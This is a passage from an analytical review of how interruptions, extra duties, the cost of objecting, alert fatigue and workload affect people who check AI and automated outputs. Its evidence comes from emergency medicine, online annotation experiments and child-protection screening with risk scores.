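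Westbrook later studied prescribing, which differs from checking but also requires comparing several pieces of information. In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records then reviewed the 239 medication orders that 28 of the physicians wrote and found 208 errors. Of these, 181 were legal or procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation, and 27 were clinical, such as a drug that was unsafe for the patient.

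In a study by Westbrook and colleagues, physicians' rate of clinical errors was 2.82 times as high when they were interrupted while prescribing, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.23 to 6.49). Interruptions had no clear effect on procedural errors. Multitasking, such as typing while answering a question, was associated with 1.86 times as many procedural errors (1.35 to 2.56). Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions mainly affect the hardest part of the job, choosing the right drug, rather than routine details like abbreviations.

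The estimates are fragile because they rest on only 27 clinical errors. In the same analysis, the estimated clinical error rate is about 16 times as high after a poor night's sleep, with an interval from about 5 to 56, and few people would accept that figure as it stands. Physicians may also be interrupted more often when treating difficult patients, whose prescriptions are easier to get wrong.

Errors were not linked to how busy the department was, measured by the number of patients per doctor and the urgency of their cases. But busy departments probably produce more interruptions, so an analysis that already accounts for interruptions could show little remaining effect of workload. The result may not mean that a heavy workload is harmless as long as nobody interrupts.

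Randomised experiments avoid the problem of difficult patients, and their results have been less alarming. Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, asked hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose written cases, and interrupted some of them partway through. The first experiment used word puzzles as interruptions. The second used realistic requests from colleagues, and participants couldn't go back to the part of the case they had already read. The third added time pressure.

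| Experiment | Residents | Accuracy score when interrupted | Accuracy score without interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 42 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Realistic requests | 78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Added time pressure | 30 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The first two experiments are too small to be conclusive. If the 78 residents in the second were evenly split between groups, the result is compatible with interruptions lowering the score by about 15%. Scores in the third varied much less between people, and on the same assumption its result is compatible with a loss of at most about 7%. Interrupted residents took longer in all three experiments, though the difference was significant only in the second. They may have protected their accuracy by spending extra time, which a reviewer with a full queue doesn't have.

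In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians listened to a student's account of a patient and were interrupted with a heart tracing to read. Switching tasks had no detectable effect on how accurately they read the tracing. But the tracing was the interruption, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to the task that people leave and return to.

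*Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, found that interruptions were associated with delays and higher mental workload, but only one of its studies reported a link with higher error rates. *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians* calls the evidence linking multitasking to errors inconsistent. In *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, more interruptions were associated with more errors and near errors, but nurses corrected about 68% of the errors themselves.

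Patient Safety Solutions' *Interruptions in the ED* (2018) describes a study in which physicians finished interrupted tasks in less time, perhaps because they were catching up. These tasks had seemed to take longer until the researchers corrected for a bias in how long they had observed each task. Patient Safety Solutions suspects that interrupted tasks are especially prone to omissions, though the study's timings can't confirm this.

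The evidence that interruptions delay work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause people to miss errors. The best reason to expect missed errors comes from the nurses, whose job includes a fixed series of checks that are easy to skip after an interruption. A reviewer who works through a checklist from memory is in a similar position, while one who can reread a short document before deciding is more like Alajaji's residents.

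### Too little work, and tasks that keep people alert

Removing all of reviewers' other duties can also cause problems. People who watch for rare events over long periods tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. This is a particular risk when a machine does nearly everything and a person only waits for its mistakes.

Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory*, argued that undemanding work shrinks a person's capacity for attention. They had people drive in a simulator with different levels of automation. To estimate capacity, they compared how much people got done on a side task with how long they spent looking at it. When the driving demanded less, people got less of the side task done for each second they looked at it. If the theory is right, an underworked monitor is poorly prepared to handle a sudden fault,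 even though she seems to have attention to spare.

An extra task can sometimes help. In *Potential Benefits and Costs of Concurrent Task Engagement to Maintain Vigilance* (2011), Atchley and Chan had people take a long, monotonous drive in a simulator. Those given a word task towards the end kept to their lane better than those given none. Similarly, the restaurant staff put in more effort when they had a few more tables.

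However, in the first experiment of a 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people spotted gauge faults faster when the computer took over the joystick task. Their accuracy also improved, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit faded as people got more practice. Participants had three active tasks in ten-minute blocks, so taking one away relieved them without leaving them bored. By the same reasoning, an added duty could improve an underworked reviewer's checking but worsen a busy one's.

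The type of task matters as much as how busy the reviewer is. Atchley and Chan's drivers watched the road while doing a verbal side task, so the two overlapped little. The same side task would probably impair proofreading, because both require language. A task that can wait until the reviewer has finished an item is much safer than one that needs an answer within a minute, because she can switch when she has nothing to hold in mind. Some tasks may even help the check, like the survey question that prompts a physician to go back and look for omissions.

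### Which added duties these findings cover

Watching a second queue during the check is the closest match to the flight-simulator experiments. The reviewer has to divide her attention between two streams, and if one comes from a machine with steady accuracy, she will tend to look at it less. The match is best when errors pass quickly, as when someone supervises a live chatbot or a stream of alerts. If the drafts wait until she opens them, she can't miss one by looking away, but she may still read it while partly attending to the other queue.

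Answering messages is more like the interruptions in the hospital studies. The harm to the check should depend on whether the messages can wait and how much the reviewer has to remember. A clinic could remove most of the switching within a check by letting physicians answer messages between notes. This is harder to do for urgent results, because an on-call physician can't put them off until she has finished reading.

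A form that the reviewer has to fill in while reading is a second task, but one that she completes after deciding can't distract her from the check, which is already over. The flight-simulator experiments and the interruption studies give little reason to expect harm from a form completed at that point, and its main drawback is the time it takes from each item. However, if the organisation wants all the forms by the end of the day, she may try to remember her answers for one draft while she is checking the next.

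## When agreeing with the machine is less work than objecting

Suppose a physician suspects that a drug dose in an AI-drafted note is wrong. She can sign the note with one click, but if she sends it back, the clinic requires a 15-minute incident report. She writes the report only for notes she rejects, and only after reading them, so she may read as carefully as she would without the requirement. But because objecting takes more work than agreeing, she may sign notes that she would otherwise have sent back.

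Let p be her estimate, after reading, of the chance that the note is wrong. B is what stopping a real error is worth to her, F is what a false objection costs her, and c is the extra work that comes with any objection. Objecting is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)F + c

which is the same as

p > (F + c)/(B + F)

The right-hand side is the probability of an error above which she objects. Suppose she would give up 90 minutes to stop a real error and would lose 10 minutes to apologies and delay after a false objection. Without the report, she objects whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%, and the report raises that threshold to 25%.

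This is enough to double the number of missed errors. When 10% of notes are faulty, moving from 10% to 25% has about the same effect as raising the threshold did in the earlier table of d' values, where missed errors rose from 10 to 20 per 1,000 items.

Requiring a reviewer to write a report whenever she objects mostly affects doubtful cases. She still objects to a note she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong, but signs one she thinks is 20% likely to be wrong. If objecting led to a 90-minute meeting instead, she would gain nothing by objecting, even when she was certain the note was wrong.

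A higher threshold can be reasonable because the clinic also loses the 15 minutes the report takes. However, the physician does all the work of the report and may bear only a small part of the harm from an error. If an error harms the patient and the clinic as much as losing 990 minutes would, objecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2.5%, even with the report, but her own threshold is ten times as high.

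Objecting can also mean waiting. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes a study in which eight people made animated sketches with AI proposals. They often accepted an imperfect proposal because a better one wasn't worth the wait, though five of the eight stepped in at least once. Sometimes they also expected a later stage to smooth out small flaws. A reviewer who believes someone further along will catch an error has a similar reason to let it through, because her own objection seems less valuable.

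Checking whether an objection is justified also takes work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that explanations of an AI's advice prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A longer explanation that takes more time to verify could therefore fail to help.

### An experiment with emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller amount of extra work for objecting, with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers had set the figures by hand so that they could control the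 errors.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The researchers also made the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

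Participants who had to type in the right figure objected less often and accepted more of the wrong figures. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, but *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, reports them for people who had no bonus and saw three correct figures first. For them, the typing requirement lowered the odds of objecting to a figure by about 14% and the odds of wrongly flagging a correct one by about 21%. The odds of missing a wrong figure rose by about 11%, but this estimate is barely larger than its standard error, so the rise in missed errors is less well established than the drop in objections.

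The requirement didn't make participants less accurate overall. In the preprint, those who had to type judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for those who didn't, though the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. A higher threshold for objecting would produce this pattern, because it reduces both false and justified objections. But typing may also have helped people check, since they had to look in the table for the right figure and may have discovered that the AI's was correct.

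The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence about pay in general, because a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the basic payment. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, which a bonus would not help them learn. In Beck's thesis, the typing requirement reduced objections more among people with a chance of the bonus, a result Beck finds difficult to interpret.

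The AI's early performance had no meaningful effect either. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were not noticeably better at spotting later errors. They may have started with firm opinions of AI or judged each figure afresh.

Attitudes to AI made more difference than the typing requirement. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. In the thesis, the half who viewed AI more favourably had about 38% higher odds of missing a wrong figure than the more sceptical half, and were less accurate overall.

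However, the sceptics also wrongly flagged more correct figures, which did little harm to their scores because four of the seven figures were wrong. The thesis's estimates for its reference group suggest that the sceptics would have been slightly less accurate (about 63%, compared with 65%) if only 10% of the figures had been wrong and everyone had kept the same error rates. Sceptical reviewers therefore may not make fewer mistakes in an organisation whose AI is usually right. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may have differed in other ways that affected their checking.

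The experiment is weak evidence of how strongly professionals respond to heavier duties. Typing a number takes seconds, and ten tables may be too few for the effort to become tiresome. A child-protection screener who has to complete paperwork to override a risk score must do more work than the participants did, but also has far more reason to care about the outcome. No group checked figures from a human, so the experiment can't show whether people correct a machine less readily than they correct a person.

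As a remedy, Beck and colleagues propose that one group of people judge the figures and another correct those that the first group flags. For the first group, objecting would then be as easy as approving. The organisation would still have to pay for the corrections, and the second group might have to reread the table.

### A duty attached to both choices

If a duty takes the same effort whether the reviewer agrees or objects, it doesn't make objecting relatively harder, so it shouldn't raise the threshold for objecting. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested such a duty in a data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and an AI gave each of them eight suggestions. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. One group of 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion.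 Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision, including acceptances.

The students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, though this difference could be due to chance. Because they didn't reject more of the sound suggestions, a lower threshold for objecting can't explain the result.

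The table gives rough values of d' for both experiments. The rates for the emissions figures are the thesis's estimates for its reference group, which had no bonus and no early errors.

| What the person had to do | Flawed items accepted | Sound items rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark emissions figures as correct or incorrect | 32% | 37% | 0.80 |
| Also type the right figure after an objection | 34% | 32% | 0.88 |
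| Accept or reject writing suggestions | 65% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Also write a reason for either decision | 41% | 14% | 1.31 |

With the typing requirement, people objected less, but d', which measures how well they told good suggestions from bad, hardly changed. It was much higher when people wrote reasons. The rates combine people with different thresholds and items of different difficulty, so the exact values of d' are not very informative, but the difference between the two results is large.

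Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without. A reviewer who has to clear a fixed number of items may not have the extra three minutes. If she makes time to write reasons by reading less, requiring them could do more harm than good.

Many of the reasons were also vague. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a general endorsement, such as "worth adding". Ten of the 64 students still accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 20 of the 65 in the other group. Tao and colleagues show that the requirement worked, but not whether it made students think about each suggestion or just slowed them down. They ran the experiment only once, in a single class, so it is unclear whether people would still write honest reasons after doing so every day for several months.

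Many commercial writing assistants return a long list of suggestions and offer to apply them all at once, so accepting everything takes one click, while rejecting a single suggestion means going through the list. When one group of students could accept the whole list this way, about a third did. A similar share accepted everything when students had to decide on each suggestion separately, which suggests that extra clicks alone did little to make them more selective.

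### When the AI is confident

Reviewers also decide how much effort to put into a check before they know whether they will object. If an AI is confident and usually right, a check is less likely to find an error, so it can seem less worthwhile even when agreeing and objecting take the same number of clicks.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants classified statements as true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Participants put in less effort when the estimate was close to 0% or 100%, but this did little to weaken the evidence they gathered themselves.

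The participants would have done better by agreeing with the AI more often. Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of statements that people classified correctly when the AI estimated a probability x that the statement was true. They adjusted the AI's estimates so that, for example, 95% of the statements with an estimate of 95% were true. Anyone who always follows such an AI classifies a share of max(x, 1 − x) correctly, which is 95% when x is either 95% or 5%. When the AI was confident, participants classified a significantly smaller share correctly.

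Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave too much weight to evidence they had found themselves. This overconfidence, which is a different problem from complacency, accounted for almost all of the shortfall. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that at least 7.7% of wrong answers came from errors in combining the AI's estimates with the participants' own evidence.

From these results, Agarwal and colleagues worked out that the most accurate way to divide the job was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and have people decide the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases made almost no difference, because an uncertain estimate added little to what people found out for themselves. In a second round of the experiment, the accuracy of all five arrangements tested was within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted.

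If every case needs a human decision, however, the estimates are useful. People did significantly better with them than without them. A simplified version with only three signals, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the full estimates.

These findings support the idea behind Bartolucci and Vivo's model, that it can be sensible to spend little time on items that look safe. But they depend on the AI's confidence being accurate. If only 80% of the statements with an estimate of 95% were true, a reviewer who relaxed at 95% would be checking less carefully where one statement in five was false. Many organisations employ reviewers because they don't know which of their AI's high-confidence outputs are wrong. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad, whereas a rare error in a drug dose can matter more than many errors in a patient's appointment history.

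### Why relying more on AI under time pressure can be sensible

*Reliance* means accepting an automated output in place of one's own judgement, rightly or wrongly. Rastogi and others (2022), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people follow an AI's suggestion more closely when they have less time to decide. An added duty that takes time from the check could therefore increase reliance even if objecting takes no more effort than before.

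Relying more on the machine when time is short can improve accuracy, though. Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of items correctly when she has seven minutes for each, and 70% when she has two. She checks the outputs of two AI systems, one right 85% of the time and the other 60%. With seven minutes, she should trust her own judgement over both systems. With two, she should follow the better system and use her own judgement on the other's outputs. If she instead follows both, her accuracy compared with using her own two-minute judgement rises by 15 percentage points on the first system's outputs and falls by 10 on the second's.

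Time pressure can improve reviewers' choice of which algorithm to trust, because reviewers who are short of time have more to gain from learning which one is good. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), Snyder, Keppler and Leider ran a laboratory experiment in which people served customers with advice from an algorithm. People were more willing to follow the advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. The extra reliance probably helped those with a good algorithm.

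In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds helped most. People who tended to accept the AI's wrong answers also used the assistance differently from people who didn't.

If reviewers agree with an AI more often after their organisation gives them another duty, the organisation should find out which outputs they now accept that they would have rejected before. The extra agreement is harmful if the AI was wrong in most of the cases where reviewers used to overrule it, but if it was usually right in those cases, the added duty may have improved their decisions by accident.

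### Alerts that are easier to dismiss than to follow

Some organisations add a second automated system that warns the reviewer about suspicious outputs. Agreeing with this second system takes more work than disagreeing, because the reviewer has to investigate any warning she takes seriously but can dismiss the others with a click. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond to fewer warnings after receiving too many, especially when most are of little use.

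Ignoring every warning can make sense for a reviewer. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to investigate a warning, and stopping a real error is worth 90 minutes of her time. Investigating is worthwhile only if at least one warning in six is right. If only one in 20 is right, she saves time by dismissing them all, and the few real errors among them get through.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. If this effect compounds, they would be about a third as likely to accept a reminder that was one of four as one that appeared alone.

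Acceptance also fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The amount of work, such as the number of patients a clinician saw, had no clear link with acceptance. Clinicians also didn't become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time, as they would have if they had simply got used to them.

These results suggest that the number and usefulness of the warnings matter more than how busy the clinician is. But visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients, who leave the clinician less time for each reminder. A clinician may also dismiss a repeated reminder because she already rejected it for a good reason. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians ignored useful warnings, though removing pointless repeats would still save them time.

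### What happens when managers count only the added duty

Managers can easily count completed forms, cleared warnings and answered messages, but they can rarely see how carefully somebody read a draft. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom developed the standard economic theory of jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks much better than others.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and effort on one can make effort on another harder, for instance because time is limited. When it does, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may therefore do better with a fixed wage and no bonus, even though a bonus would get more of the measured work done.

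The earlier 60-item example shows how large this shift might be. The miss rate after r minutes of checking was 0.05 + 0.95e^(−0.4r), so an extra minute improves the chance of catching an error by roughly 0.38e^(−0.4r). Suppose the reviewer cares about catching errors and checks each item for seven minutes, the point at which another minute of checking is worth as much to her as another minute on the added duty. If the organisation then doubles the reward for time spent on the duty, she stops checking when another minute would still be twice as useful as it was at seven minutes, which is ln 2/0.4, or about 1.7 minutes, sooner.

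The reviewer's miss rate rises from about 11% to about 17%. If the organisation doubles the reward again, she checks for only about 3.5 minutes and misses about 28% of errors. The reward could be money, praise for answering many messages, or relief from a manager who complains about unanswered ones.

This calculation assumes that more time on the added duty always earns more credit. A two-minute form can't take up much extra time, because the reviewer gains nothing more once it is complete. An inbox that never empties is more dangerous, because each message she answers earns her more credit.

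Holmström and Milgrom's theory also suggests giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. Beck and colleagues propose a similar split between judging and correcting, though for a different reason. Splitting the tasks is less useful when doing one helps with the other. If answering a survey question about omissions prompts a physician to go back and look for them, rewarding complete surveys could improve her checking too.

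The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* doesn't test this theory, because it rewarded accurate judgements, not the typing. A proper test would reward people for the added duty and measure how many errors they miss in the core check.

Managers can also discourage objections by counting how many items each reviewer clears. A physician who takes seven minutes to check a note could check about two more in the 15 minutes it takes to write an incident report about a faulty one. If she signs the faulty note instead, it counts towards her total like any other.

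## Child-protection screeners under heavy load

In the United States, anyone who suspects child abuse or neglect can phone a child-protection hotline. A screener takes the call and helps decide whether to *screen in* the report, that is, accept it for investigation. Wrongly rejecting a report leaves a child in danger, while wrongly accepting one puts a family through a needless investigation and uses up an investigator's time.

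Many agencies now give screeners a computer-generated risk score, so researchers can compare screeners' decisions with the score and with how busy the agency was that day.

### From a phone call to a decision

Tang and colleagues describe the screeners' job in a draft paper, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening*. They don't name the county they studied, but they cite documents from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as the agency's own.

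The screener answers the call, enters the allegations into the agency's system and runs a risk model. The model combines details from the call with the county's records on the household and produces a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years. The score doesn't measure whether the caller's allegation is true.

If the call and the records leave too much unclear, staff may gather more information in the field, typically when the report concerns a child of three or younger. The screener then recommends screening the report in or out, and a supervisor makes the final decision, often after discussing it with the screener. The law requires an investigation for some reports, so staff have this choice only for the others.

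Two protocols guide some of these decisions. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate. If the score is 11 or lower and no child is under 12, the system recommends screening the report out. In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score. For the many reports that fall under neither protocol, the screener sees a score without a recommendation.

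A supervisor can override either protocol but has to complete extra documentation to do so, so this is a real example of work that is required only when someone disagrees with the protocol. The supervisor does the paperwork, but a screener who wants an override has to persuade someone who will then have more to do. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how long the paperwork takes or whether it discourages overrides.

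### Stricter screening when the agency is busy

Tang and colleagues analysed 40,647 reports from 2017 to 2022 that staff were free to screen in or out. They estimated how the odds of a report being screened in changed with workload, after accounting for the risk score, type of allegation, children's ages, time of year and which screener took the call.

When the agency had 100 more open cases, the odds of screening in a similar report were about 0.76 times as high. When it received 20 more reports on the same day, they were about 0.94 times as high. The agency screens in about 48% of reports. A report with a 48% chance of being screened in would have about a 41% chance with 100 more open cases, and just under a 47% chance with 20 more reports that day.

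New reports take up a screener's time, but open cases take up little of it because other staff look after families who already receive help from the agency. The agency received about 42 reports on an average day, roughly three for each screener on duty, so 20 more is a large increase. If screeners were rejecting reports because they had to rush, the number of new reports should matter a great deal, yet it made little difference. The odds of screening in a report also rose by about 13% for every ten additional investigators at work. Staff seem to have been responding to how much the agency could handle.

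This is a shift in the threshold for screening in, not a sign of less careful checking. The draft has no measure of how long screeners spent on each call or how much of the record they read on busy days. It does give an overall false-negative rate of 2.28%, based on screened-out reports after which the county removed a child within 90 days, and an overall false-positive rate of 18.74%, based on investigations that led to no services. But Tang and colleagues don't break these rates down by workload, which would be the obvious way to look for worse checking.

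The workload may not have caused the stricter decisions. For example, a publicity campaign about child abuse could bring in many more calls about milder problems, and staff would be right to reject more of them. The risk score and the type of allegation capture only part of how serious a report is. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and are still working on methods to address it.

They also argue that a stricter threshold at busy times is sensible, because the risk model doesn't account for how many families the agency can investigate. Investigations took only slightly longer when more of them were open. A 10% increase in open investigations went with a 0.8% to 1.7% increase in their length, depending on the analysis. The draft doesn't establish whether this delay does more harm than leaving some families uninvestigated.

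### A doubtful U-shape

Tang and colleagues mainly claim that staff depart from the risk score more often when the workload is low or high than when it is moderate. They count a decision as a deviation if staff screen out a report with a score of 15 or more, or screen in one with a lower score. By this definition, 36% of decisions were deviations. But the agency makes no recommendation at 15, so a deviation often doesn't go against any recommendation.

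The numbers in the draft give only weak support for a U-shape. If x is the number of open cases in tens, the part of the model that depends on open cases is

−0.128x + 0.0003x²

This curve reaches its lowest point at x = 0.128/(2 × 0.0003), or about 213, which means roughly 2,130 open cases. The data ranged from 1,637 to 2,129 open cases. Taken at face value, the coefficients therefore mean that deviations become rarer as workload rises and level off at the very top of the range.

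Rounding makes the shape of the curve uncertain. The printed 0.0003 could stand for anything from 0.00025 to 0.00035, which puts the lowest point anywhere from roughly 1,830 to 2,560 open cases. At 1,830, deviations would fall and then rise within the data, while at 2,560 they would fall throughout. More decimal places would help, but the estimates would still have sampling error. Checking whether deviations increase over the busiest part of the range would be a more direct test.

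### Whether busy screeners defer to the score

A screener short of time might also rely more on the score. The table shows how this would differ from a stricter threshold and from careless reading, assuming high-scoring reports are more serious on average.

| What staff do at busy times | High-scoring reports | Low-scoring reports |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stronger signs of danger | Screened in less often | Screened in less often |
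| Follow the score more closely | Screened in more often | Screened in less often |
| Read less carefully and ignore the score | Screened in less often | Screened in more often |

Tang and colleagues say that staff rejected more high-risk reports when the workload was high, which fits a stricter threshold and is the opposite of deferring to the score. However, their printed results don't show high- and low-scoring reports separately. Deviations from the score had no clear link with the number of new reports that day, though they should have become rarer if time pressure made staff defer. Deviations did become rarer as open cases increased, but a stricter threshold could also cause this, because staff who screen out more low-scoring reports agree with the score more often.

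In the working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025), Wu used national child-protection data from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties before and after they adopted predictive screening tools with counties that had not adopted them. After adoption, the substantiation rate, which is the share of investigations that confirm maltreatment, fell by about 15%. Investigations took 7.36 days longer, an increase of about 14%, and the number of investigations didn't rise. Wu's explanation is that staff under caseload pressure accept the tool's recommendation instead of analysing the case, so they send investigators to the wrong families.

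The substantiation rate fell only for reports from professionals such as teachers and doctors, which investigators confirm more often than reports from relatives or neighbours. Wu takes this as evidence that the tools cause staff to misclassify reports that used to be easy to judge. Another possible explanation is that the rate for other reports was already too low to fall much.

Falling substantiation is at best indirect evidence that screeners deferred to the tool, though. Tools like Allegheny County's predict whether a child will eventually enter foster care. A family can have a high long-term risk even if nobody can prove the latest allegation, so screeners who used the score as intended could also lower the substantiation rate. Investigators might have started to require more proof, or counties might have changed other procedures when they introduced the tool. Wu's measures (the number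 of investigations, their length and how many confirmed maltreatment) can't separate these explanations, because none of them records what score a screener saw, how the screener used it or how much time they had.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, a random subset of which came with a risk score. The transcripts suggest that staff rarely deferred to the scores. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but largely disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to the family's history. The researchers found only two cases in which staff changed their decision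 because of a high score.

The recordings began soon after the county introduced the tool, so staff may have come to defer to it later. They also show teams that had time to talk, rather than a screener working alone with callers waiting. But if Wu's mechanism is common, it is surprising that so little of it appears when staff are discussing new scores aloud.

### When the score is wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County's scoring tool let researchers study what screeners do with incorrect scores. The county introduced the tool in August 2016, and for some time afterwards the system retrieved some of the model's inputs incorrectly, often as zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the score that screeners saw with the one they should have seen for 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low for 53% of reports, too high for 24% and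 exactly right for 22%, though most errors were small.

Screeners were using the tool. After its introduction, they screened in 77% of the reports that should have received its highest-risk flag, up from 65% before, and 49% of other reports, down from 61%.

But screeners did not rely on the score alone. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that they screened a report in were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with the same correct score and no error. These families also turned out to need more help. After an investigation, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high. Screeners had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

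The comparison has a weakness because the fault was more likely to affect some kinds of family than others. The families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated. The results therefore show that screeners used other information, but not that they realised the score was wrong.

There was one hint that screeners relied too much on the system. It wrongly gave its highest-risk flag to 41 reports, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report. The odds of screening in these reports were about 2.4 times as high as for similar reports without the error, and investigations of them seemed less likely to lead to services. With only 41 reports, neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if screeners sometimes went along with a flag because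 disagreeing took more work.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why screeners coped so well. They could look up the correct records themselves, they had time to do so, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. An added duty would leave less of that time, so the same screeners might catch fewer faulty scores. The study didn't compare busy and quiet days, so this is a guess.

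### An added tool that improved decisions

Adding a tool to a screener's job can also help. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial of a risk score, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five people review new reports each weekday morning. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance of removal to foster care. Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

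Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams investigated the same share of families in both groups, about 30%, so a lower threshold for investigation can't explain the difference. They investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who weren't, which suggests that the score helped them tell serious reports from the rest.

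The score was calculated from child-welfare records that the teams could already see. Without it, one team member would search the records during the meeting while another took notes. Grimon and Mills analysed these notes and concluded that the score let the teams think about the current allegation in light of the family's history, instead of spending their effort finding that history. The benefit was greatest for complicated reports.

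The tool in this trial was therefore the opposite of a typical added duty. It gave staff one more thing to look at but spared them a tedious search, and they could ignore it when it wasn't useful. A compulsory form with the same information might not have worked as well. Grimon and Mills also mention Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial of a similar tool. That tool slightly shortened team discussions, but the trial was too small and too disrupted by the pandemic to detect effects on children.

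### Heavier caseloads for investigators

More research exists on the caseworkers who visit families after screening. Their job is different, but they too must decide how much evidence to gather while other cases wait.

New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), cut the average caseload in its investigative units from 13.2 in November 2017 to 7.3 two years later. The agency believes that lower caseloads lead to more thorough investigations, and it commissioned researchers at Chapin Hall, a policy research centre, to look for a link between caseworkers' time and what happened to children. According to ACS's *Workload Study*, differences in time use explained no significant variation in service referrals, repeated maltreatment or foster placements once the researchers had accounted for the characteristics of each case.

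This result is weak evidence that time doesn't matter. As with the radiologists' difficult scans, hard cases take longer and are more likely to go wrong. This could hide the benefit of extra time if the researchers' data didn't fully capture how hard each case was. Staff also estimated the times themselves, in a survey with nearly 2,000 possible questions.

ACS also reports that ambiguous cases take a lot of work because ruling out an allegation requires more information. If caseworkers lose time to an added duty, they will probably find it hardest to finish a thorough check of these cases. Supervisors and managers were also spending much of their time on administrative work not directly related to overseeing cases. An agency that relies on a supervisor to catch a screener's mistakes should therefore count the supervisor's added duties as well.

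The mix of work may matter as well as the amount. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Workload Management in Child Welfare*, surveyed 1,244 caseworkers in a Midwestern state. Caseworkers were more likely to call their workload unmanageable and to work overtime if they had more than 12 investigations, the state's limit, or if they handled two or more types of case at once, such as investigations and long-term support. The second finding fits the earlier evidence on switching between tasks, but offices sometimes assign mixed caseloads because they are short of staff, and the shortage could also cause the overtime. The study did not measure how well caseworkers did their work.

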